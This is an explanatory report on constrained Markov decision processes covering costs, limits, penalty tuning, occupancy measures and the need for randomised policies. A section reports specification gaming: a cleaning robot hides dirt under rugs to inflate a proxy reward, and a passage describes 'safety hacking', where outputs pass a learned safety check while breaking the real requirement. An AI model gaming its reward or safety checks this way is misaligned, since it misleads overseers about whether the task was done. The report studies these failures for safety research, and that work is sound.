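# Constrained Markov decision processes, and why constrained reinforcement learning can express goals that a single reward cannot

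## Markov decision processes with and without constraints

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices in which the aim is to get as much reward as possible while keeping one or more expected costs within set limits. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has a reward but no cost limits. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to running systems such as roads, warehouses and telephone networks, have studied constrained versions since at least the 1960s. More recently, CMDPs have become a standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

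Ordinary reinforcement learning expresses everything the designer wants as a single reward at each step. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses some of those wants as separate limits. For some problems, these limits can't be replaced by penalties subtracted from the reward, because no single reward on the same states and actions singles out the behaviour the designer asked for. Researchers disagree about how much this result proves, and much of the disagreement is about what "policy", "reward" and "goal" mean.

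### The ordinary process

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly at random.

An MDP specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, and the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It also has a starting distribution, which gives the probability that a run begins in each state, and a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, introduce these last two only with the objective,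 while Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include them in the definition. For an ordinary MDP, this choice only affects presentation. With constraints, the starting distribution can change which policy is best, so it is safer to treat it as part of the problem.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward is also Markov, meaning that each pair of state and action has a single reward that does not depend on the time step or on earlier events. An MDP with finitely many states and actions is called a finite MDP, and the cleanest results hold for these.

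A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it may look at the whole history of states and actions so far, and it may randomise, giving each available action a probability instead of naming one. Narrower classes come from taking these freedoms away:

- A *history-dependent* policy uses the past as well as the present.
- A *Markov* policy uses only the current state and the time.
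- A *stationary* policy uses only the current state, so it treats every visit to a state alike.
- A *deterministic* policy never randomises.

A stationary deterministic policy is a lookup table with one action per state. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such tables. Stationary policies that may randomise form a continuum, because the probability of choosing the first action in each state can take any value from 0 to 1. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that the field has no standard terminology here, and that authors disagree even on whether "stationary" rules out randomising. This report uses "stationary" for policies that may randomise as well as for deterministic ones.

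To compare policies one needs a score. The return of a single run is the discounted sum of its rewards. Because the starting state, the transitions and perhaps the policy itself involve chance, the return varies from run to run, and the value of a policy π is the expected return:

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all this randomness, and s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite, and we could not use total reward to rank two policies that both keep collecting reward. Researchers then usually compare the average reward per step.

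An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Every finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, so the agent needs neither memory of the past nor randomness. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) states a stronger version, in which a single such policy is optimal for every starting distribution. Not every optimal policy has to be deterministic, however. If two actions in some state are tied for best, any random mixture of them is also optimal. Such mixtures matter a great deal once constraints are added.

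The usual way to find the optimal table is dynamic programming. Write V(s) for the best value obtainable from state s, and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving to s′. Then V satisfies the optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best action in a state maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Given V, one can choose the best action in each state without considering what the policy does in other states or how the agent reached the current one.

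Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of one scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the wording to Sutton in 2004 and to his later textbook with Barto. A problem with separate limits seems, on its face, to be an exception.

### Adding a limit

A CMDP takes an MDP and adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. A cost c(s, a) has the same form as a reward, a number for each state and action, and it accumulates in the same way. Write C(π) for the expected discounted total of the cost under policy π, and d for the limit. With one cost, the problem is:

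maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

"All policies" means every policy, including those that use the full history and those that randomise. A policy is feasible if it keeps every expected cost within its limit. Feinberg and Shwartz define an optimal policy for the constrained problem as a feasible policy that earns at least as much reward as any other feasible policy.

A constraint treats cost differently from a penalty subtracted from the reward. A policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is ruled out, however much reward it earns. Among policies within the limit, only reward matters. If d is 0.25, a policy with expected cost 0.24 is preferred to one with expected cost 0.01 if it earns even slightly more reward. A designer who would prefer lower cost even under the limit should include that preference in the reward.

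Sometimes no policy is feasible. Szepesvári points out that this is easy to check with a single cost, by ignoring the reward and solving the ordinary MDP that minimises the cost. If the minimum cost exceeds the limit d, no policy can meet the constraint. If the limit is high enough, the reward-maximising policy meets it anyway. The interesting cases lie between these two, where the constraint is binding, meaning that the agent could earn more reward without it.

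C(π) is an expectation, so the limit applies to the average over runs, not to each run. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint, several of them stricter than this one, which they call among the most popular. They attribute its popularity partly to cost and reward having the same mathematical structure. If both use the same discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of the two is the weighted sum of their values, and a large family of solution methods uses this property.

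Many authors write constraints as additional rewards that must reach a threshold instead of costs that must stay under a limit. Szepesvári does this, as do Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which also uses the long-run average per step where others use a discounted sum. The two forms are equivalent because the negative of a cost can be treated as a reward, so "cost at most 0.25" becomes "reward at least −0.25". Which form is easier to read depends on the task. A limit on energy use is naturally a cost, while a success rate that a robot must maintain is more naturally a reward with a threshold.

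Every MDP is a CMDP with no constraints, so CMDPs are at least as general as MDPs. They can express more goals only if some constrained problem cannot be restated as an unconstrained one by choosing a suitable reward.

### A courier with two routes

For example, suppose a courier robot can take one of two routes from a depot to deliver a parcel. The short route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 1, while the long route has a reward of 6 and no cost. The limit on expected cost is 0.25. If the cost counts trips through a crowded corridor, this limit allows an average of one such trip in every four deliveries. The run ends on delivery, so discounting has no effect.

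Only one state involves a decision, so a single number p, the probability of taking the short route, defines a stationary policy. The expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and the expected cost is p.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 10 | 1 | No |
| Short route half the time | 8 | 0.5 | No |
| Short route a quarter of the time | 7 | 0.25 | Yes, exactly |
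| Always the long route | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Without the limit, the robot should always take the short route, which earns 10 but incurs four times the permitted cost. The only other deterministic policy, always taking the long route, meets the limit but earns 6 and uses none of the cost allowance. Taking the short route with probability p = 0.25 uses the whole allowance and earns 7. No permitted policy earns more, because reward rises with p and the limit keeps p from going above 0.25. The best policy for the constrained problem therefore has to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

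For any cost limit d between 0 and 1, the best feasible reward is 6 + 4d. When d is 1 or more, the robot can take the short route every time, so the constraint no longer binds and the best reward stays at 10. No policy can satisfy a negative limit, because the lowest possible cost is 0.

The example also shows why the starting distribution belongs in the problem. Suppose that half of all runs begin at the depot and the other half begin further along the long route, past the point of choice, where the robot drives on at no cost. The average cost over all runs is now p/2, so p can rise to 0.5 before the average cost reaches the limit. The routes, rewards and costs at the depot are unchanged, but the robot should now take the short route on half of its trips from there instead of a quarter. Szepesvári constructs a two-state example in which, similarly, no single stationary policy is best for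 all starting distributions.

In an ordinary MDP, the optimality equation lets the agent choose the best action in each state separately. When states share a cost limit, how much risk the agent may take in one state depends on how much of the limit it uses in the others and on how often it visits them. Feinberg and Shwartz note that dynamic programming usually cannot solve constrained problems directly, and that linear and convex programming, which handle all the states together, are more natural tools.

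### From highway repair to reinforcement learning

The theory of MDPs grew out of work in the 1940s and early 1950s on inventory control, statistical testing and games. Feinberg and Shwartz credit Richard Bellman with the systematic study of dynamic programming. They report that many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, because a stochastic game with one player is an MDP. Ronald Howard's book on policy iteration, a method that improves a policy round by round, then started the systematic study of MDPs. Until roughly the early 1980s, most research focused on optimality equations and how to solve them.

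Constraints entered the theory of MDPs through linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Around 1960 several researchers found that they could write an MDP as a linear program. This gave ordinary MDPs another solution method, but it was more useful for constrained ones, because a limit on expected cost adds only one more inequality to the program. In *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965), Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein recommended linear programming for problems that run for a finite number of steps and have many side constraints, which dynamic programming would struggle to handle. Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes included a chapter on constrained problems.

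The best-known early application is road maintenance. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (1982), by Kamal Golabi, Ram Kulkarni and George Way, describes a system that produced maintenance policies for each mile of Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account of the system's successor, the original used a Markov process to describe how traffic and weather wear the pavement down and how far repairs at different levels of funding restore it. It then used linear programming to find the cheapest way to keep the network at specified standards. The objective is to minimise cost, and road quality is the constraint. A randomised policy is also less strange for a road network than for a single robot, because repairing a stretch in poor condition with probability one quarter can mean repairing a quarter of such stretches.

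Golabi and colleagues reported savings of 14 million dollars in the first year, fiscal 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and forecast another 101 million over the following four years. The first figure comes from the people who built the system and the second is a projection, so neither comes from a controlled comparison. Still, an agency was willing to use a model of this kind to manage real roads.

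The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), came later. Altman considered a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, few losses and high throughput, and sought the policy that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. These objectives are common in communication networks, and network engineers went on using the framework. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) give an example from wireless transmission. To minimise delay alone, a device should always transmit at the highest possible power, because that makes each transmission more likely to succeed. Engineers therefore minimise the costs of delay subject to constraints on average and peak power.

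A linear program needs the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent does not know, so the agent has to work from experience. The earliest learning methods on Szepesvári's reading list date from 2003 to 2005 and include an algorithm by Vivek Borkar, whom Szepesvári calls a pioneer of the field's main approach. More work came after 2017, when Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that tries to respect the limits even while the agent is still learning. In a table of representative work, Wachi and colleagues list 22 papers from 2017 to 2023 that use the expected-cost formulation, and at most eight for each of the other formulations.

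Much of the early motivation came from robotics and autonomous driving. Wachi and colleagues highlight a newer use, fine-tuning large language models, where developers want to encourage helpful answers and prevent harmful or biased ones. They cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues, as a representative way to balance these goals.

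## Why the policy that is best for the reward can be unacceptable

Without a limit, the courier robot takes the short route every time and incurs far more cost than the designer can accept. The robot has found the best policy for its reward, so the fault lies in the reward. This can happen in four ways. The reward may leave the cost out. It may give the cost so little weight that violations still increase the total reward. The right weight may depend on facts that the designer does not know. Or the reward may measure a proxy that the agent can increase without doing what the designer wants. A separate limit on cost helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

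### Costs that the reward leaves out

The courier's reward has no term for the crowded corridor, so a route through the crowd and an equally quick route around it would score the same. Leaving something out of a reward amounts to indifference about it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is rewarded for progress towards its destination but not for its passengers' comfort. Such a car may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that make the ride unpleasant.

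Designers also leave out things that never come up in training. In an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot trains on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The designer's reward gives 1 for reaching the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer forgot to penalise, so the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid it. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes treating the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and having the robot avoid terrain about which the reward provides little evidence.

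A cost limit would not have helped, because a designer who forgets to penalise lava will also forget to limit it. Constraints help once the designer has thought of the cost and must decide how to include it.

### Prices that make violations worthwhile

The obvious way to include a cost is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments for constrained learning, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. OpenAI had seen unconstrained agents behave this way in training.

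Published rewards for autonomous driving often have this flaw. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and studied the rewards in ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. The crash had the higher total under seven of those nine rewards.

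Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better. Suppose that a completed trip is worth 10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as a parked car, so any car that crashes less often scores better by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision for nine rewards. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score at least as well as a parked car. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither fact comes close to explaining a gap of that size.

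One argument for small penalties is that a car penalized heavily for its early crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward should still match the risk that people will accept.

The same problem can occur without any physical danger. *MC-CPO* (2026) deals with tutoring software that receives rewards for keeping students engaged and fixed penalties when they learn too little. If the engagement reward is large enough, keeping students busy without teaching them can still be the policy that earns the most reward.

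### Prices that depend on unknown facts

A higher penalty would correct each of these rewards, if the designer knew how high to set it. Suppose the courier robot's designer subtracts 5 for each unit of cost. The short route is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, less than the long route's 6, so the robot always takes the long route and stays within the limit.

Suppose the reward for the short route rises to 12, perhaps because customers start paying more for quick delivery. With the same penalty, the short route is now worth 12 − 5 = 7, so the robot takes it every time, at four times the permitted cost. A robot with a limit of 0.25 instead of a penalty still takes the short route on a quarter of its trips, and now earns 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.5.

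Making the corridor safer can have the same effect. Suppose the short route still gives a reward of 10, but the corridor empties and the expected cost of each short trip falls from 1 to 0.5. The penalty per trip falls to 2.5, so the short route is worth 7.5 and the robot again takes it every time. Its expected cost rises from 0 to 0.5, which is twice the limit.

| Situation | Break-even penalty | With a penalty of 5 | With a limit of 0.25 |
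|---|---|---|---|
| Short route pays 10 and costs 1 | 4 | Always long: cost 0 | Short on 1/4 of trips: reward 7 |
| Short route pays 12 and costs 1 | 6 | Always short: cost 1 | Short on 1/4 of trips: reward 7.5 |
| Short route pays 10 and costs 0.5 | 8 | Always short: cost 0.5 | Short on 1/2 of trips: reward 8 |

The break-even penalty is the extra reward from the short route divided by its extra cost. Above it the robot always takes the long route, and below it the short one. To choose a safe penalty, the designer has to know what each route will pay and cost, including after any change. To set the limit, the designer only has to know how much cost is acceptable. (No penalty makes a quarter of trips the one best choice, which is a case of the general result that a single reward can't always do the work of a limit.)

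With more than two routes, nobody can read the break-even penalty off a table. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that designers have no way to convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about deep learning in general, and illustrate it with a classifier that must give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, while the six largest raised it to 75% or more and reduced accuracy. A method that adjusts the penalty during training hit the target with 15 of the 20 values tried for its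 own step size. They concede that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked, but object that each attempt requires a full training run and that a penalty that works for one problem rarely works for the next.

The search gets harder with each added requirement. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on a navigation task of the kind a video-game character might face. The agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements:

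- look at a marker 90% of the time;
- stay off lava 99% of the time;
- avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

For each requirement, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at every step where the agent broke it. They tried every combination of seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination, they trained a new agent for three million steps and then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

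When the only requirement was to look at the marker, all seven agents met it, and many also navigated well. When the lava requirement was added, only 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents met them all and performed well.

These numbers show how much computation the search takes, but they don't rule out good penalties. Seven values per penalty is a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues accept that expertise or a cleverer search would help somewhat. Part of the drop also comes from the lava, which gets in the way of reaching the goal much more than looking at a marker does.

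Roy and colleagues instead specified how often each behaviour may occur and let the algorithm adjust the penalties during training. This worked for each requirement on its own, but when they imposed five at once, the agent learned to obey all five and failed completely at reaching the goal. They then added a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and used the weight on this constraint to boost the main reward for as long as the agent fell short. With this addition, the agent met every requirement and reached the goal, without a search over penalties.

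Limits may also need adjusting from one setting to another, though often in units that an engineer understands. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for seven legged robots weighing from 11 to 135 kg, using three reward terms and 11 constraints. Between robots, they changed some of the limits but only one reward weight, for motor torque, which varied thirtyfold. For example, a required foot clearance of 7 cm suited a large four-legged robot but was too high for a small one. An engineer can guess a suitable clearance from the length of the leg, whereas a reward weight has no such physical meaning.

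An agent also has to relearn how to meet a limit when the task changes, even if the limit stays the same. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), an agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization moved from operating a faucet to pressing a button, and its violations rose sharply. A method designed to preserve earlier learning avoided this rise but succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for Constrained Policy Optimization. In the courier example, the limit gives the right policy after each change only once the robot has found the new solution.

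### Rewards that the agent can game

A reward often measures a proxy for what the designer wants, and the proxy usually, but not always, goes along with the real aim. Knox and colleagues found that in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, the reward depended on habits associated with good driving as well as on good outcomes. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

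*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies this in a small environment. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt raises this reward as much as picking it up. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin, and the robot never receives it in training.

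A robot trained only on the proxy reward, which is the sensor's score, earned 23 out of a possible 24, but its true reward was 0. It covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still holding dirt when the episode ends. The robot trained with this cost also earned a proxy reward of 23, but its true reward was 2 out of 4, and it covered no dirt. Because the proxy reward was the same for both robots, it could not be used to tell which one was cleaning.

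Osei presents the fix as constrained reinforcement learning, but the training only subtracts a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. This changes the reward without solving a constrained problem, because there is no limit on the cost and nothing adjusts the penalty to meet one. The improvement also can't be attributed to the penalty alone, since the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, where new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, the true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. Osei tested the fix on only one layout.

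The more unusual part of Osei's paper is an exact account of the gap between proxy and truth. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin, or is under a rug, or is still in the robot's hands at the end. The gain in proxy reward therefore equals the true reward plus the cost. For the first robot this is 2 = 0 + 2, and for the second 3 = 2 + 1. The second robot's remaining unit of cost must be dirt that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes its policy as free of that behaviour. (The gains of 2 and 3 are also hard to square with identical final scores of 23, if both robots started from the same layout.)

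If the identity holds, a strict cap of K on the cost in every episode would guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K. Osei proposes this cap but did not train a robot under it. The guarantee also requires the cost to cover every way of cheating, which Osei could manage because the environment has only two. In a more complex environment, the agent may find a trick that no cost covers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes more generally that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly chosen reward.

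### Why not choose a better reward?

One might reply that the reward should be designed more carefully. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* that improving the reward is simpler than adding a cost function, which gives the designer one more thing to specify. They also work out how large a penalty has to be in tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state.

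The required penalty depends on two properties of the environment, D and C. D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy which eventually finishes can take. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1. When rewards per step run from −1 to 0, any penalty larger than D/C ensures that the best policy minimises the chance of ending in an unsafe state. With D = 10 and C = 0.5, this threshold is 20. If the environment is more random and C falls to 0.1, with the same D, the threshold rises to 100.

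A designer would rarely know D or C, and calculating them exactly means examining every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. In simulated navigation tasks, their agents avoided unsafe states better than constrained methods with the limit set to 0. This approach suits designers who want as few violations as possible, but not those who want to allow a certain rate, because the penalty is built to minimise violations. With such a penalty, the courier would always take the long route and earn 6, though the designer would accept some short trips to earn 7.

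To design a reward that produces a particular rate of violations, a designer must know how much reward the agent could gain from each further violation, under policies it has not yet learned. With several requirements, the designer needs this figure for all of them at once, since each depends on the others. In practice, people tune the reward by trial and error. Of the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, eight had authors who described how they designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted it until the trained agent behaved well. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and conditions used to tune it.

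Sometimes the designer knows how much reward a unit of cost is worth. If the cost is electricity at a known price, subtracting the bill from the reward is right, and a hard limit on consumption would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They add that constraints make developers more accountable, because anyone can see when a developer raises a limit from 0.25 to 0.5, while lowering a penalty has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

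### Costs can be wrong too

A constraint still needs a cost function, and somebody has to write or learn it. Ray and colleagues favour constraints but report the criticism that constrained learning only moves the specification problem from one function to another. If the courier's cost comes from a camera with a blind spot along one wall, the robot can keep to that wall and take the short route through the crowd on every trip. Its recorded cost would be 0, so it would meet the limit. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for an output that passes a learned safety check but breaks the real requirement.

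Roy and colleagues warn that arbitrary cost functions can produce unforeseen behaviour just as rewards can, and that limits on these costs are hard to set by intuition. They propose using only costs that are 1 when a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a frequency, such as 1% of the time on lava, which a designer can choose without knowing how the agent will learn. Such a limit is easier to understand, but someone still has to define "on lava" correctly.

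Ray and colleagues respond to the criticism by pointing out that developers can learn costs from human feedback, as they do rewards. They also conjecture that costs will carry over between tasks better than rewards. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. The conjecture is plausible for the cost, but less so for the limit on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) used the same limit of 20 on six simulated robot tasks. The limit worked for some tasks, but on two it drove the reward of every method close to zero, including one that had the true cost function.

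## Occupancy measures and the need to randomise

After choosing a cost and a limit, a designer still has to find the best policy within that limit. For the courier robot this takes one line of algebra, because reward and cost both rise linearly with the probability of taking the short route. When the agent can return to a state or has decisions to make in several, its action in one state changes how often it reaches the others, so reward and cost are no longer linear in the action probabilities. The usual solution is to describe a policy by the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Reward and cost are linear in these shares, however many states there are, and simple geometry shows when a policy has to randomise.

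### Measuring time instead of choices

Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a world with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay or move right. In the right state it can only stay. Suppose for now that every run begins on the left, that γ = 0.5, and that each step that begins in the left state earns a reward of 1. If the agent stays with probability p whenever it is in the left state, its expected return is 1 + 0.5p + 0.25p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.5p). An agent that always moves right earns 1, and one that always stays earns 2. An agent that stays with probability 0.5 earns about 1.33 on average, which is less than 1.5, the average of the other two returns.

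The occupancy measure of a policy gives each state-action pair the discounted share of time that the agent spends on it:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step 1, and likewise for the other steps. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as averaging over a random time. If the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, then ρ(s, a) is the probability that the agent's last action was a, taken in state s.

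The agent that stays half the time spends 1/3 of its discounted time on each of three things: staying on the left, moving right and staying on the right. The first two happen in the left state, so it spends 2/3 of its discounted time there.

To get the expected return from these shares, multiply each one by the reward for that pair, add them up and undo the factor (1 − γ):

R(π) = [ Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

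The sum runs over all state-action pairs. The formula follows from the definition of the return. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's probability at step t times its reward, and summing over steps before pairs gives ρ. In the example, the return is (2/3)/0.5 = 1.33, as before.

This expression is linear in ρ, and so is the expected cost C(π), which has the same formula with c in place of r. If one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its expected reward and expected cost are therefore halfway between theirs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward and expected cost, whatever the reward and cost functions are.

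### The flow equations

Not every set of shares is possible. An agent that starts on the left with γ = 0.5 spends at least half of its discounted time there, because the first step alone counts for half. The general rule is a balance of arrivals. Write μ(s) for the probability that a run starts in state s. Then every occupancy measure satisfies one equation for each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) p(s | s′, a′)

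The left side is the agent's total share of time in s. The first term on the right covers runs that start in s. The second covers arrivals from every pair (s′, a′), with a factor of γ because an arrival comes one step after the action that caused it. The equation follows from separating the first step from the later ones in the definition of ρ. For the left state in the example, the equation reads 2/3 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, since the agent arrives there only by staying.

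These are called the flow equations. Adding them over all states shows that the shares sum to 1, so that requirement needs no separate equation.

The converse also holds, and it makes the equations useful. Any set of non-negative numbers that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To find the policy, divide each pair's share by the total share of its state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

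Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In the example, staying on the left has a share of 1/3 out of the left state's total of 2/3, which gives back the probability of one half. If a state's total share is 0, the agent never reaches it, so the policy can choose any action there.

Once the action probabilities are fixed at these ratios, the only unknowns in the flow equations are the states' total shares, and the equations have exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. The original numbers and the new policy's occupancy measure both satisfy these equations, so they must be equal.

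### Why stationary policies are enough

A constrained problem allows policies that use the whole history, but the agent can do without them. The derivation of the flow equations does not assume that the policy ignores the past, so the occupancy measure of any history-dependent policy also satisfies them. Dividing the shares as above then gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and the same expected value of every cost. So if the constrained problem has an optimal policy, it has a stationary one.

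For example, suppose the agent in the two-state world makes a single random choice at the start of each run. With probability 1/3 it stays on the left forever, and with probability 2/3 it moves right at once. It has to remember the choice, so the policy is not stationary. Its share for staying on the left is 1/3 × 1, and its share for moving right is 2/3 × 0.5, which is also 1/3. The agent that makes a fresh fifty-fifty choice at every step has the same shares.

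The two policies have the same expected totals, so a limit on expected cost can't distinguish them, but they produce very different runs. A third of runs under the first policy never leave the left state, while under the second the probability of staying there for ever is 0. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum draw the same distinction in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (2008). Mixing deterministic policies at the start can always reproduce the occupancy measure of a randomised stationary policy, but not always the probabilities of whole runs.

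The argument also works only if reward and cost have the same discount factor, because ρ depends on γ. Suppose a machine can work or rest at each step. Working earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. The reward has a discount factor of 0.9. The cost has a discount factor of 0, so only the first step's cost counts, and the total discounted cost must not exceed 0. The best policy is to rest once and then work for ever, which earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A stationary policy treats every step alike, so it can meet the limit only by never working, and it earns 0.

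### Corners and cuts

The flow equations and the requirement that no share is negative are all linear. Together they define a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, like a polygon or a cube but often in many more dimensions. Each point of the polytope is an occupancy measure, and the corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies.

The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) prove this by counting. At a corner of a set defined by m linear equations in non-negative unknowns, at most m unknowns are positive. There is one flow equation per state, so a corner has at most as many positive shares as there are states. If every state has some chance of being the first, every state also needs at least one action with a positive share. Each state therefore has exactly one such action, and the policy is deterministic.

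For the other direction, *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a deterministic policy's occupancy measure can't be a mixture of two different ones, each with positive weight. A positively weighted mixture of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both numbers are zero. So if two occupancy measures mix to give the deterministic policy's, both must be zero wherever it is zero. Their policies can then take only the deterministic policy's action in each state they visit, so both occupancy measures equal the deterministic policy's.

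*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that if every policy visits every state, the occupancy polytope has the same pattern of corners and edges as the set of stationary policies. With two states and two actions in each, the stationary policies form a square, with one axis for each state's probability of choosing the first action, so the occupancy polytope is a quadrilateral.

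Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove for long-run averages that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in a single state. Moving along the edge between them therefore means randomising only in that state. The position along the edge usually differs from the action probability, because the two policies visit the state at different rates. In the two-state world, the policy that stays half the time lies only a third of the way from "always move right" to "always stay". An agent that always stays spends twice as much discounted time on the left as one that moves right at once, so weights of 1/3 on "always stay" and 2/3 on "always move right" give the two actions equal shares of the discounted time there.

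The expected reward is linear in ρ, so it reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner. If a whole edge or face ties for the maximum, its corners are still optimal. This is a second proof that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

A cost limit is also linear, so it makes a flat cut through the polytope and removes everything on one side. The original corners that remain are still deterministic policies, but new corners appear where the cut crosses an edge, and the policies there randomise. The constraint is not binding if the corner with the highest reward remains. If the cut removes that corner, the best remaining reward is on the cut, and the best policy has to randomise unless a deterministic policy on the cut is just as good. For the courier, the polytope is a single segment with one route at each end, and the limit of 0.25 cuts it a quarter of the way along.

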